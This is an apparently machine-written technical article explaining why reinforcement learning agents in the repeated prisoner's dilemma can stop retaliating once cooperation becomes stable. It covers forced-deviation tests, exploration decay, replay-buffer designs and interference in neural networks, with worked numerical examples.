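# How reinforcement learning agents lose the habit of retaliating once cooperation is stable

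## Retaliation, cooperation and what counts as forgetting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When two such agents learn side by side in a game where each can gain at the other's expense, they sometimes settle into cooperation. Retaliation, which means defecting or otherwise penalising a partner in response to its defection, can help sustain that cooperation. An agent whose partner retaliates can learn that defecting brings it less reward overall.

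Once retaliation has led both agents to cooperate, neither encounters defection any more, but training often continues. Few researchers have directly measured whether the agents would still retaliate after this further training or, if not, what causes the change. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

### The game and its strategies

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here are those of Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, with the player's own payoff first:

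| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defection earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had by both cooperating. Repetition changes the calculation because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Payoffs in those rounds are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a payoff n rounds away is multiplied by γⁿ.

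A player that remembers only the previous round can be in one of four states, which are written in the table below as the player's own last move followed by the partner's. A strategy for such a player is a choice of move in each state.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Always-Defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | C | D |
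| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 4) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). An agent can retaliate in the two post-defection states, CD (it cooperated and its partner defected) and DD (both defected). Tit-for-Tat retaliates in both. Pavlov retaliates after CD but cooperates after DD, and it keeps defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, counted both differences from Tit-for-Tat as advantages, because Pavlov corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise let defectors invade.

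The best reply to a Tit-for-Tat partner is to cooperate every time, provided the agent values future rewards enough. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) restates and proves this standard result. With the payoffs above, it requires a discount factor over one third. Pavlov needs a higher discount factor to sustain itself against a copy of itself. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition, which for these payoffs is a discount factor above one half.

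### Why the loss is invisible

Suppose a partner cooperates for three rounds, defects in the fourth, and cooperates again in the fifth and sixth. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in every round except the fifth, when it retaliates for the defection. An Always-Cooperate player cooperates throughout. If the partner never defected, the two players would make the same moves and earn the same payoffs in every round.

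That one move determines whether defecting is worthwhile. Over six rounds, the partner would earn 18 points from mutual cooperation, 19 by defecting once against Always-Cooperate, and 16 by defecting once against Tit-for-Tat.

Game theorists have long known that two different strategies can behave identically in play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the reverse of unused retaliation. Against a partner who always defects, a strategy that would reward cooperation earns exactly what Always-Defect earns, because there is never any cooperation to reward. Evolutionary theorists point out that if nobody defects, nothing selects against unconditional cooperators, so a Tit-for-Tat population can drift towards unconditional cooperation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) notes that this drift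 "eventually invites defectors".

An agent's partners can tell no better than an outside observer whether it would still retaliate. In the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues, agents saw only each other's most recent move, so an agent looking for someone to exploit could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a Tit-for-Tat player that had just cooperated. A longer memory would help only if it included an earlier defection, and even then it would show only how the player used to respond, which further training may have changed.

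### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Each row of the strategy table above is a policy. Many learning methods derive a policy from action values. The action value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from then on. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest value.

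Q-learning, the method in much of the work on cooperation and pricing, corrects one estimate after every round:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If two agents cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, each receives 3 and returns to CC. The estimate for cooperating in CC then moves towards 3/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating forever.

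Learners explore because an agent that always took the action it currently rated highest would never find out whether another was better. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε. Anastassacos and colleagues held ε at 0.05 during play, so even a fully cooperative agent defected by accident in about one round in forty. Other experimenters shrink ε towards zero as training proceeds, so accidental defections die out.

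An agent can store its action values in a lookup table or a neural network. A table keeps a separate number for every state and action, eight in the game above, so updating one leaves the other seven unchanged. A neural network computes all the values from a shared set of adjustable parameters, its weights. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that changing even one parameter changes the estimates for all states and actions at once. He counts this as a strength, because the agent then learns something about nearby prices from experience at one price. Sharing parameters also makes interference possible, where training on one state changes the agent's behaviour in another.

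Learners also differ in which experience they can train on. An on-policy learner uses experience that its current policy has just produced. An off-policy learner can also use experience from older or different policies, so it can keep a replay buffer, a store of past rounds from which it draws training samples. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. This matters for retaliation because an off-policy learner may keep training on old defections for some time after defection has stopped.

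Severe interference is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen first reported it in 1989, after teaching a network the seventeen sums involving one and then the seventeen involving two. The network's score on the original sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials of the new sums, and to zero within fifteen. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the effect to the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalize. He also describes measuring the depth of forgetting by how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned it very quickly, but others did not.

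### Never learned, forgotten or unlearned

If a trained agent meets a defection and carries on cooperating, there are three possible histories behind it.

An agent that does not retaliate may never have learned to. Frick warns that a pricing agent can assign high prices to a wide range of situations because they are profitable in the ones it meets, without ever learning a response to being undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, find something similar in lookup-table agents. The table entries for situations outside the agents' usual play either still held their starting values or reflected a handful of samples, so the responses they produced were close to arbitrary.

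An agent that no longer retaliates may have forgotten how to. Forgetting here means that the agent once had the response and lost it through training on other experience, such as thousands of rounds of mutual cooperation. This requires interference, where training in one state changes the response in another. A lookup-table learner cannot forget in this sense, because its entry for CD (the agent cooperated and its partner defected) stays unchanged until the agent is next in that state.

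Alternatively, the agent may have unlearned retaliation because the rewards it received in the state that follows a defection favoured another action. This can happen as easily in a lookup-table learner as in a network. Among the agents studied by Anastassacos and colleagues, for instance, one that punished a defector became less likely to be chosen as a partner in the next round. Bertrand and colleagues note more generally that when a Q-learner with one round of memory plays against a copy of itself, Tit-for-Tat is not a stable end point of learning, whereas Pavlov and Always-Defect can be.

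Showing the agent some defections might restore retaliation that it has forgotten. But if the agent has unlearned retaliation, seeing defections would not bring it back, and might well speed up the loss, unless the rewards changed too.

### The forced-deviation test

Ordinary play between cooperators does not show whether they would retaliate, so the experimenter has to force a defection. In a forced-deviation test, the experimenter freezes both agents so that they stop learning, and usually switches off exploration as well. Once the pair's behaviour settles, the experimenter makes one agent defect for a single round and records what the other does next. Frick's version for pricing agents allows 50 periods for settling, forces one agent to set the price that would earn it the most in that one period, and then returns control to the frozen policies.

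Testing the finished agent shows only whether it retaliates now. To find out whether it lost the response or never learned it, the experimenter has to test checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training, from both before and after cooperation stabilized. If no checkpoint retaliates, this suggests that the agent never learned to, although it could have learned and lost the response between two saves. If an early checkpoint retaliates and a late one does not, the agent lost the response. Frick tested agents at several points in training and remarks that those that had learned to punish tended not to forget it until identical experiences had completely filled the replay buffer.

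Checkpoints alone are not enough to distinguish forgetting from unlearning. The training record between them is also needed, to show how often the agent was in a post-defection state and what it earned there by retaliating and by not retaliating. If it was rarely in such a state, forgetting is the natural explanation. If it was often in one and retaliation earned less, it probably unlearned retaliation. A stronger test is to restart training from the early checkpoint and discard every sample from a post-defection state before it can update the agent. If retaliation still disappears, the rewards in those states cannot be the cause.

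The record also helps show whether the agent learned the response at all. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies trading agents that sell off holdings in the same market. In addition to running a deviation test, it searches ten training runs for episodes in which an agent opened with nearly the same deviating trade unprompted, to see whether the response also occurred in training.

An agent that always defects will also defect after its partner does, so the test must compare this with what the same agent does when its partner cooperates. At early checkpoints, the pair may not be cooperating yet, in which case a forced defection changes nothing. The experimenter must therefore first place both agents in the state that follows mutual cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had to do much the same when they matched their agents with a scripted opponent that punishes forever after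 one defection, because the opponent began punishing at once when play started from a random price.

They also argue that an agent that responds to defection may not be responding to the defection itself, since their agents also cut prices after a forced price rise. They therefore add a disturbance in the opposite direction, unfamiliar partners, and agents with random policies as controls. When a policy assigns probabilities to actions, recording those probabilities is better than recording only the most likely action. If an agent's chance of retaliating falls from 95% to 55%, it has lost much of its tendency to retaliate, but a test that records only the most likely action would miss the change because that action is still retaliation.

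### Two things an agent can lose

Retaliation involves two agents, and both can forget. The agent that would retaliate can forget its policy for the state that follows a defection. The agent that might defect can lose any expectation of punishment from its estimate of what defecting would bring.

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 points. Defecting once against a Tit-for-Tat partner and then returning to cooperation yields 4 points, then 0, then 3 per round, for a discounted total of 28.3. The same defection against Always-Cooperate is worth 31. An agent that has learned to expect retaliation therefore assigns a value of about 28.3 to defecting in state CC, and it cooperates because 30 is higher. Whether the agent itself retaliates depends on its values for state CD. A lookup table stores the values for the two states separately, but in a network, training on cooperative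 rounds could shift either or both.

An agent that loses the habit of retaliating becomes exploitable, but it keeps cooperating. Its partner may keep cooperating too, because it learned its low estimate of the value of defection when defection was still punished. Cooperation can last a long time this way, even though the estimate is outdated. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret their pricing agents similarly, borrowing the term self-confirming equilibrium for a situation in which each agent's beliefs are right about everything that actually happens and are never tested on anything else.

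An agent that stops expecting retaliation starts to defect. If its partner still retaliates, that soon corrects the mistake and gives the partner practice at retaliating. An agent that has lost the habit of retaliating gets no such correction while everyone around it cooperates.

A forced-deviation test directly measures the responder's retaliation. One can measure the defecting agent's expectation by comparing its stored value for defecting with what the forced defection earned it. For agents that learn a policy without action values, the nearest substitute is the probability that they defect unprompted after a round of mutual cooperation.

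## How cooperation removes defection from the training data

As two agents learn to cooperate, they generate fewer of the rounds that taught them to retaliate. *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021), a review of how brains and machines reuse past experience, explains that a reinforcement learner's training data depend on its own earlier actions, so the data change whenever the policy changes. A program that learns from a fixed set of labelled photographs doesn't have this problem, because the rare photographs stay in the set however well it learns them.

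### How often each state occurs

The visitation distribution gives the share of rounds that the agents spend in each state when they follow their current policies. For a state s it is

d(s) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) Σ Pr(sₜ = s | π₁, π₂), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies and sₜ is the state in round t. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the next state is simply the pair of moves the agents have just made. The share of CD, seen from the first agent's side, is therefore

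d(CD) = Σ d(s) · π₁(C | s) · π₂(D | s), summed over the four states s

where π₁(C | s) is the probability that the first agent cooperates in state s, and π₂(D | s) the probability that its partner defects there. If the pair spends nearly all its time in CC, then d(CD) is close to the probability that the partner defects out of mutual cooperation. Once the partner has learned not to do that, CD all but disappears.

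The strategies from the previous section differ a lot here. Suppose both agents follow the same strategy but pick a random move 5% of the time. In the long run, they divide their time as follows.

| Strategy of both agents | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | 95.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Pavlov | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

After an accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Two Tit-for-Tat players take turns retaliating until another accident changes the pattern. With any nonzero error rate, however small, they end up spending a quarter of their time in each of the four states. Strict Tit-for-Tat players therefore get plenty of practice at retaliating while exploration lasts, but they hardly count as stable cooperators. The shortage of practice affects forgiving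 retaliators such as Pavlov. If the rate of random moves drops from 5% to 0.1%, the share of rounds that a Pavlov player begins in a post-defection state (CD or DD) drops from 7.1% to 0.15%.

A learner that trains on its experience as it arrives weights its errors in each state s by d(s), the fraction of rounds spent in that state. For the Pavlov pair with 0.1% random moves, an error in the estimates for CD therefore counts about 1/2,000 as much as an equally large error in the estimates for CC.

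### How many defections are still to come

When both agents' preferred moves are cooperative, only exploration produces defections. Many experimenters let the exploration rate fall exponentially, so that an agent picks a random action at step t with probability exp(−bt). The number of exploratory moves it can expect to make after step t is the area under the rest of that curve:

∫ exp(−bu) du from t to ∞ = exp(−bt) / b

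Economists simulating pricing algorithms have used b = 0.000004. At that rate an agent makes 250,000 exploratory moves in all, however long training lasts. About 4,600 of them remain after one million steps, 84 after two million, and one or two after three million. In the prisoner's dilemma, half of all random moves are cooperation, so about 42 of the 84 moves left after step two million are accidental defections. Over the same period, a pricing agent with fifteen prices would randomly try each one five or six more times.

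Those figures count only the occasions for retaliating. To learn whether retaliating is still better than letting the defection pass, the agent has to try both, and in a post-defection state it takes its preferred action unless it is exploring. Trying the other action therefore requires the partner to explore in one round and the agent to explore in the next. If both follow the same exploration schedule, the expected number of such coincidences still to come is roughly exp(−2bt) / 2b, which is about 42 after one million steps and 0.014 after two million. From then on, the agent will almost certainly learn nothing more about the response it doesn't prefer, whether that is retaliating or forgiving.

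There is no such cap if the experimenter stops lowering the exploration rate at some minimum. With a floor of 2%, a partner in a two-action game keeps defecting by accident in one round out of a hundred until training ends. Agents that learn action probabilities directly may have no exploration schedule. They explore because their policy still gives some probability to each action, so accidental defections become rarer as the probability of cooperating rises.

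### What a replay buffer keeps

Off-policy learners can keep training on old defections only while those defections remain in the replay buffer. The usual buffer design comes from the original deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games. As Roscow and colleagues describe, its buffer was first-in-first-out, holding the most recent one million samples and replacing the oldest with each new one.

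If the first 200,000 steps of training are a retaliatory phase and both agents cooperate afterwards, records from that phase make up 20% of a buffer of that size when it fills up at step one million. Each further step then pushes out one of these records, and none are left by step 1.2 million.

The effect on training depends on how many of those records begin in a post-defection state. If a quarter do, the full buffer contains 50,000 of them at step one million, and a random training batch of 256 records includes about thirteen. After step 1.2 million, the only post-defection records come from accidents during the cooperative phase. If such states occur at a rate of 0.001 per step, a batch has a 23% chance of containing at least one (1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁶). At a rate of 0.00001, the whole buffer holds about ten, and the chance is 0.3%.

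A first-in-first-out buffer therefore delays the loss of training data and then makes it fairly abrupt. In this example, the agent cooperates for 800,000 steps before the buffer drops the first record of the retaliatory phase. A forced-deviation test during that time could find retaliation intact, with no sign of the coming loss. This pattern is consistent with Frick's remark that his pricing agents kept their punishments until identical experiences had filled the buffer.

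Reservoir sampling gives every past step the same chance of being in the buffer. Once a buffer of capacity C is full, the learner admits the record from step i with probability C/i, and an admitted record replaces a stored one chosen at random. The retaliatory phase's expected share of the buffer is then 200,000/i, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

| Training step | Retaliatory phase in a first-in-first-out buffer | Retaliatory phase in a reservoir |
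|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 1.1 million | 10% | 18% |
| 1.2 million | 0% | 17% |
| 2 million | 0% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0% | 2% |

At ten million steps, 2% of the reservoir is still 20,000 records, and 5,000 of those begin in a post-defection state. A batch of 256 has a 72% chance of including at least one of these 5,000.

Schaul and colleagues devised prioritized replay, in which the learner favours surprising records when drawing from the buffer, meaning those with a large gap between the agent's estimate and the corrected value (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update). De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, used a version that ranks records by surprise and draws each with a probability proportional to 1/rank^0.7. Under this rule, the chance of drawing any of the ten post-defection records above depends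 on how surprising they are. If they were the ten most surprising records out of a million, a batch would include at least one with probability 99%. If they were the ten least surprising, the probability would be 0.08%, which is lower than when drawing at random.

If an agent already predicts the aftermath of a defection accurately, its post-defection records fall to the bottom of the surprise ranking. If training on cooperative rounds later makes those predictions less accurate, those records keep their low rank, because the learner recalculates a record's surprise only when it next draws that record. Records of a new defection start at the top because the learner has never used them. But prioritized sampling cannot recover records that the buffer has dropped, so with first-in-first-out storage the records of the retaliatory phase are still gone by step 1.2 million.

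On-policy learners discard each batch of rounds after using it for an update, so data from the retaliatory phase disappears from their training as soon as that phase ends. If a post-defection state occurred once in 100,000 rounds, an on-policy agent that collected 2,000 rounds for each update would encounter one in about 2% of its batches.

### Old defections come from old partners

A record of play with a partner describes the partner as it was then, so keeping every record becomes a problem when the partner changes. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) examined this problem. A Q-learner that treats other agents as part of its environment faces an environment that changes whenever they learn, and its replay buffer keeps training it on conditions that no longer hold.

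Suppose that the partner tended to defect several times in a row early in training, but now returns to cooperation immediately after a slip. Records of CD from the early period show a reward of 1 for retaliating and 0 for cooperating. Retaliating in CD would now earn 4 and lead to DC, while cooperating would earn 3 and lead back to CC. An agent that replays the old records is learning to deal with a persistent defector it no longer faces, which could preserve retaliation.

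Old records of being punished for defecting can also keep the partner's estimate of the return from defecting low, as long as they remain in its buffer.

Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to weight each record by how likely the other agents would be to act the same way today:

weight = π_now(b | s) / π_then(b | s)

where b is what the other agents did in state s. If the partner used to follow one defection with another 90% of the time and now does so 5% of the time, a record of retaliating against a repeated defection gets a weight of 0.05/0.9, or about one eighteenth. The correction is exact only when the agents can see the full state. It also requires the partner's action probabilities, which an experimenter who trains both agents will have. For retaliation it has an awkward consequence, because it shrinks the influence of many of the old records that a reservoir was meant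 to preserve. Records in which the partner's reaction would be the same today keep their full weight.

The alternative is to give the agent a "fingerprint" with every record, two extra inputs that give the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network can then distinguish old experience from new, so it no longer has to fit one set of values to every version of its partners. But this might also limit how much replay preserves retaliation, because a network could learn to retaliate when the fingerprint indicates an early stage of training but not when it indicates the present. Foerster and colleagues had no reason to test for that, since their agents were a team with a shared reward.

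Teams of three or five soldiers in the video game StarCraft fought an equal number of enemies controlled by the game. The exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Agents without a replay buffer did worst in every setting. Foerster and colleagues explain that once exploration became rare, these agents overfitted to their preferred behaviour, which is very close to the problem with retaliation. When a random action took them into an unusual state, the action values there were out of date, or updates made elsewhere had distorted them. Agents with ordinary replay did better, even though the replayed data was stale. Fingerprints greatly improved the performance of networks without memory, and the weights helped those networks slightly. Networks with memory gained less, because they could often infer the stage of training from how erratically the team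 was moving.

Before this work, researchers training several deep learners together mostly discarded stale data. Foerster and colleagues mention that some switched replay off, while Leibo and colleagues, studying how cooperation and defection emerge, used short buffers of recent experience. Both choices help an agent keep up with a changing partner, but they leave it with few records of defection once defection stops.

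### Experiments on buffer composition

Most experiments that vary the contents of a replay buffer involve a single agent, with no partner who could defect, but they still test whether keeping a wider range of experience preserves behaviour that the agent has stopped using. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015), de Bruin, Kober and colleagues studied a robot control problem in simulation and on real equipment, and found that training could fail when the samples covered too narrow a range of states and actions. They stressed the value of "negative experiences" far from the best policy. For a pair of cooperators, rounds after a defection are much the same kind of experience.

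One of de Bruin and colleagues' 2018 experiments is a fairly close parallel to losing retaliation. Their agent controls a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it to one side and then up the other. The buffer held the latest 50 episodes, and exploration fell to a tenth of its initial strength by episode 500. In one run they illustrate, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes, though it preferred one. As exploration declined, the buffer filled with swings in the preferred direction, and by episode 390 the agent could no longer swing the pendulum up in the other. Its preference then flipped several times in quick succession, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

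Both directions earn the same reward, so the agent gained nothing by dropping one of them. It therefore forgot that direction rather than unlearning it. De Bruin and colleagues chose this run to illustrate the effect, but their averages over 50 runs also show that performance with a first-in-first-out buffer declined as exploration fell.

They also tested the explanation directly, by replacing some of the agent's real experiences with simulated ones that used randomly chosen states or actions. This made learning on the pendulum much more stable, particularly with small buffers. Since the learning method was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the narrowness of the data was causing the instability. Reservoir sampling worked about as well as keeping every experience, even though the reservoir could hold only 50 episodes.

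A second task, in which the agent had to position a steel ball using four magnets whose pull varies sharply from place to place, gave nearly the opposite result. Agents with a small buffer of recent experience did best at the normal control speed, and even much larger networks trained on all the data did worse. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the task demands great precision in the states the agent visits, and that fitting the rest of the data interferes with this. If cooperation in some game required similar precision, remembering defections might worsen an agent's everyday play. The prisoner's dilemma, with two actions and four states, seems unlikely to require it.

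The learning method also matters. The pendulum agent used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses a continuous action and another estimates its value. When de Bruin and colleagues divided the pendulum's actions into fifteen discrete steps and used a deep Q-network, more varied data seemed to hurt performance. They point out that a Q-network only needs to rank the best action highest, whereas an actor-critic method needs the critic to estimate correctly how value changes between actions. Many of the experiments on cooperation use Q-learning with a few discrete actions, so they may not see the large benefits that varied data had for the pendulum agent.

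The pendulum experiments also compared rules for deciding which records to overwrite, and some of these would be poor at preserving post-defection records. One rule keeps the experiences in which the agent explored most strongly. In a social dilemma, it would keep the agent's own accidental defections, from which the agent learns to expect punishment. It would tend to discard the rounds in which the agent responded to a partner's accidental defection, because the agent was usually not exploring then. Another rule overwrites the least surprising experiences. De Bruin and colleagues warn that a learner using this rule may discard records from a region it predicts well and be unable to recover them if its predictions there deteriorate.

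On six further simulated robot tasks with constant exploration, the choice of what to store made much less difference, and first-in-first-out and reservoir buffers performed similarly. This is expected from the arithmetic above, because recent data stay varied as long as the agent keeps exploring.

Larger experiments confirm that a modest sample of old data can preserve old skills. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, trained one network on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, switching between them in a repeating cycle. Without replay, performance on a task started to fall as soon as training moved to another. On a puzzle with keys and doors, the network without replay averaged a score of 10.9 over all of training, compared with 19.9 for a network trained on that task alone. When half of the training data came from a replay buffer, the average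 rose to 18.1. It was the same when the buffer held only 5 million of the 900 million total frames, although the smaller buffer allowed slightly more forgetting.

Part of the improvement came from an additional penalty, applied on replayed data, for departing from the action probabilities and value estimates the network had when it first collected that data. Without this penalty, the puzzle score was 16.6. If an agent had learned to retaliate, the penalty would pull it towards its old response in post-defection states even if the rewards there had come to favour another one. The penalty would slow both unlearning and forgetting, and a researcher could not easily tell which of the two it had prevented.

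These tasks had a big advantage over retaliation because each recurred repeatedly and took up a substantial part of the training. In *Using Curiosity for an Even Representation of Tasks*, Pathmanathan, Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser (2023) object that a reservoir stores data in proportion to the time an agent spends on each task, so it neglects short ones. The falling percentages in the reservoir column above are an example. Their method treats each jump in the agent's prediction errors as the start of a new task and gives every task an equal share of the reservoir. If such a system recognised a retaliatory phase and a cooperative phase as separate tasks, each would keep half of the space however long cooperation lasted.

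Pathmanathan and colleagues tested their buffers on standard control problems and simulated robot-arm tasks, and report that the buffers resisted forgetting better than earlier designs in two of three settings. The exception was a setting in which the task changed slightly at every step. They attribute this to prediction errors staying high throughout, so that the errors no longer mark where one task ends and another begins. When two agents gradually learn to cooperate, the change may be more like that setting than like a sudden change of task.

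Whether rare experience is worth keeping depends on what the designer wants the agent to be good at. *Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2018 comparison by Isele and Cosgun of four rules for deciding what to store: the most surprising experiences, those with the highest expected return, a sample that matches the overall distribution, or one that covers the possible states as evenly as possible. Matching the distribution usually worked best. Covering the states evenly worked best when the most important tasks had received little training, as is the case with retaliation. Favouring high returns would probably be the worst rule for preserving retaliation, since the victim of a defection earns 0 in that round and often little in the next. Some designers store rare but important experience separately, as Lipton and colleagues did with dangerous states.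 Developers of language models replay older training data to protect existing skills.

Hafez and colleagues replaced the buffer with a map that merges similar states into single points and links each point to the ones that followed it. To train the agent, the system picks a point at random and then one of its links. If each state has its own point, a state that has occurred a million times is no more likely to be picked than one that has occurred ten times. With one point for each of the four states of the prisoner's dilemma, half of the training samples would begin after a defection by the partner. On four simulated robot tasks, the map needed 40–80% less memory than an ordinary buffer and performed about as well. It would still hold stale data, because it updates its record of what follows a state only when the agent returns to that state. After a long period of cooperation, its points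 for CD and DD would still describe the partner from the retaliatory phase.

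## How training on cooperative rounds changes the response to defection

A shortage of defections deprives an agent of practice at retaliating, but it does not by itself change how the agent would respond to one. This is clearest in a lookup-table learner. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study agents that store one score for each state and action and turn the scores into probabilities. A policy-gradient learner adjusts such scores directly to raise its expected reward. On each update, the score for action a in state s changes in proportion to

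d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

where d(s) is how often the agent visits the state, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes the action there, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage, meaning how much more it earns than the agent's average in that state. If the agent never visits a state, d(s) is zero and the scores there stay as they are. Mei and colleagues use this to show that an agent can keep a bad policy forever in a state that training leaves out. It would keep a good one just as long.

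Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, warn that a neural network's policy can drift back towards disasters it has learned to avoid once those disasters have almost disappeared from its training data.

### How an update in one state reaches another

Let f(x) be a network's output in state x, such as an action value or the score behind a probability. If the network trains on state y, its output in x changes by approximately

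Δf(x) ≈ η · δ(y) · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(y)⟩

Here η is the learning rate and δ(y) is the error at y, or more generally how strongly training pushes the output there up or down. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each parameter, how much the output at x would change if that parameter increased slightly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Tang and Berseth (2024) derive this formula for both value and policy networks in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*.

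In a lookup table, two states share no parameters, so the inner product is zero. In a network it is usually not zero, and if it is positive, pushing the output down in y also pushes it down in x. Whether that does harm depends on which output was wanted in x, and *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the inner product alone cannot distinguish interference from useful generalization.

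The formula is accurate only for small updates, and in ordinary networks the gradients change during training. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi prove in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) that in infinitely wide networks the inner products stay constant, even when the training batches keep changing. One can then add up the effects of a whole training run on a state that never appears in it. They tested their version of the theory only on a small grid world.

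### A worked example

Take an agent that defects with probability

σ(b + w·x), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The input x is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 if it has just cooperated, so the bias b affects every round and the weight w affects only the rounds after a defection. With b = −2 and w = 4, the agent defects 12% of the time after its partner cooperates and 88% of the time after its partner defects, so it is a slightly error-prone Tit-for-Tat player.

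Suppose that this agent trains only on rounds that follow cooperation, and that cooperating earns it a fixed advantage A over defecting because its partner still retaliates. If the agent then retaliates less, the cause must be forgetting, as in the filtered training run described earlier.

The score for defecting is b + w·x, where x is 0 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Its gradient with respect to (b, w) is (1, 0) after cooperation and (1, 1) after defection, and the inner product of these two gradients is 1. Therefore, when training on a cooperative round lowers the score for defecting after cooperation, it lowers the score for retaliating by the same amount.

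If p is the probability of defecting after cooperation, exact policy gradient lowers the bias at the rate ηA·p(1 − p). Solving this equation gives the time the bias takes to fall from −2 to b:

t = e⁻ᵇ − 2b − eᵇ − 11.25

One unit of time is 1/(ηA) updates. If the learning rate times the advantage is 0.01, for example, one unit is 100 updates.

| Time | Bias | Cooperates after cooperation | Retaliates after defection |
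|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 88% |
| 15 | −3 | 95% | 73% |
| 51 | −4 | 98% | 50% |
| 147 | −5 | 99.3% | 27% |
| 404 | −6 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 1,099 | −7 | 99.9% | 5% |

By time 51, cooperation has risen by 10 percentage points and retaliation has fallen by 38. After that, the agent's usual behaviour barely changes, but retaliation keeps falling.

The asymmetry arises because the logistic curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes the same effect in classifiers, whose predictions change less when they are already confident. An agent that began with w = 8 would retaliate 99.8% of the time at first and still 98% of the time when the bias reached −4. The bias can therefore fall a long way before a test would detect any loss in a very confident response.

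The drift slows because the agent has less and less left to learn about cooperating. Each drop of one in the bias takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. But the drift doesn't stop, because the ideal policy here is to cooperate with certainty, which would require an infinitely negative bias. Mei and colleagues prove that this slowdown is general to exact softmax policy gradient, where the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

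Even in the bottom row of the table, the agent's odds of defecting are about 55 times higher after a defection than after cooperation, because w has not changed. The agent still distinguishes the two situations but hardly acts on the difference.

### When interference spares or strengthens retaliation

How a policy responds to defection after this training depends heavily on how it represents the two states. All of the policies below start by defecting 12% of the time after cooperation and 88% of the time after defection. They then train on cooperative rounds until they cooperate 98% of the time.

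| How the policy computes its score for defecting | Retaliation at the end |
|---|---|
| Shared bias, plus a weight active only after defection | 50% |
| Shared bias, plus a separate weight for each state | 73% |
| Separate entry for each state (lookup table) | 88% |
| Shared bias, plus one weight multiplying −1 after cooperation and +1 after defection | 88% |
| No bias, one weight multiplying −1 after cooperation and +1 after defection | 98% |

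When each state has its own weight, the weight for cooperative rounds takes half of the change, so the score for retaliation falls only half as much. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse a model of this kind, in which two situations call for opposite actions. They find that a single shared bias is enough for learning in one situation to set back learning in the other, and that removing the bias eliminates the interference.

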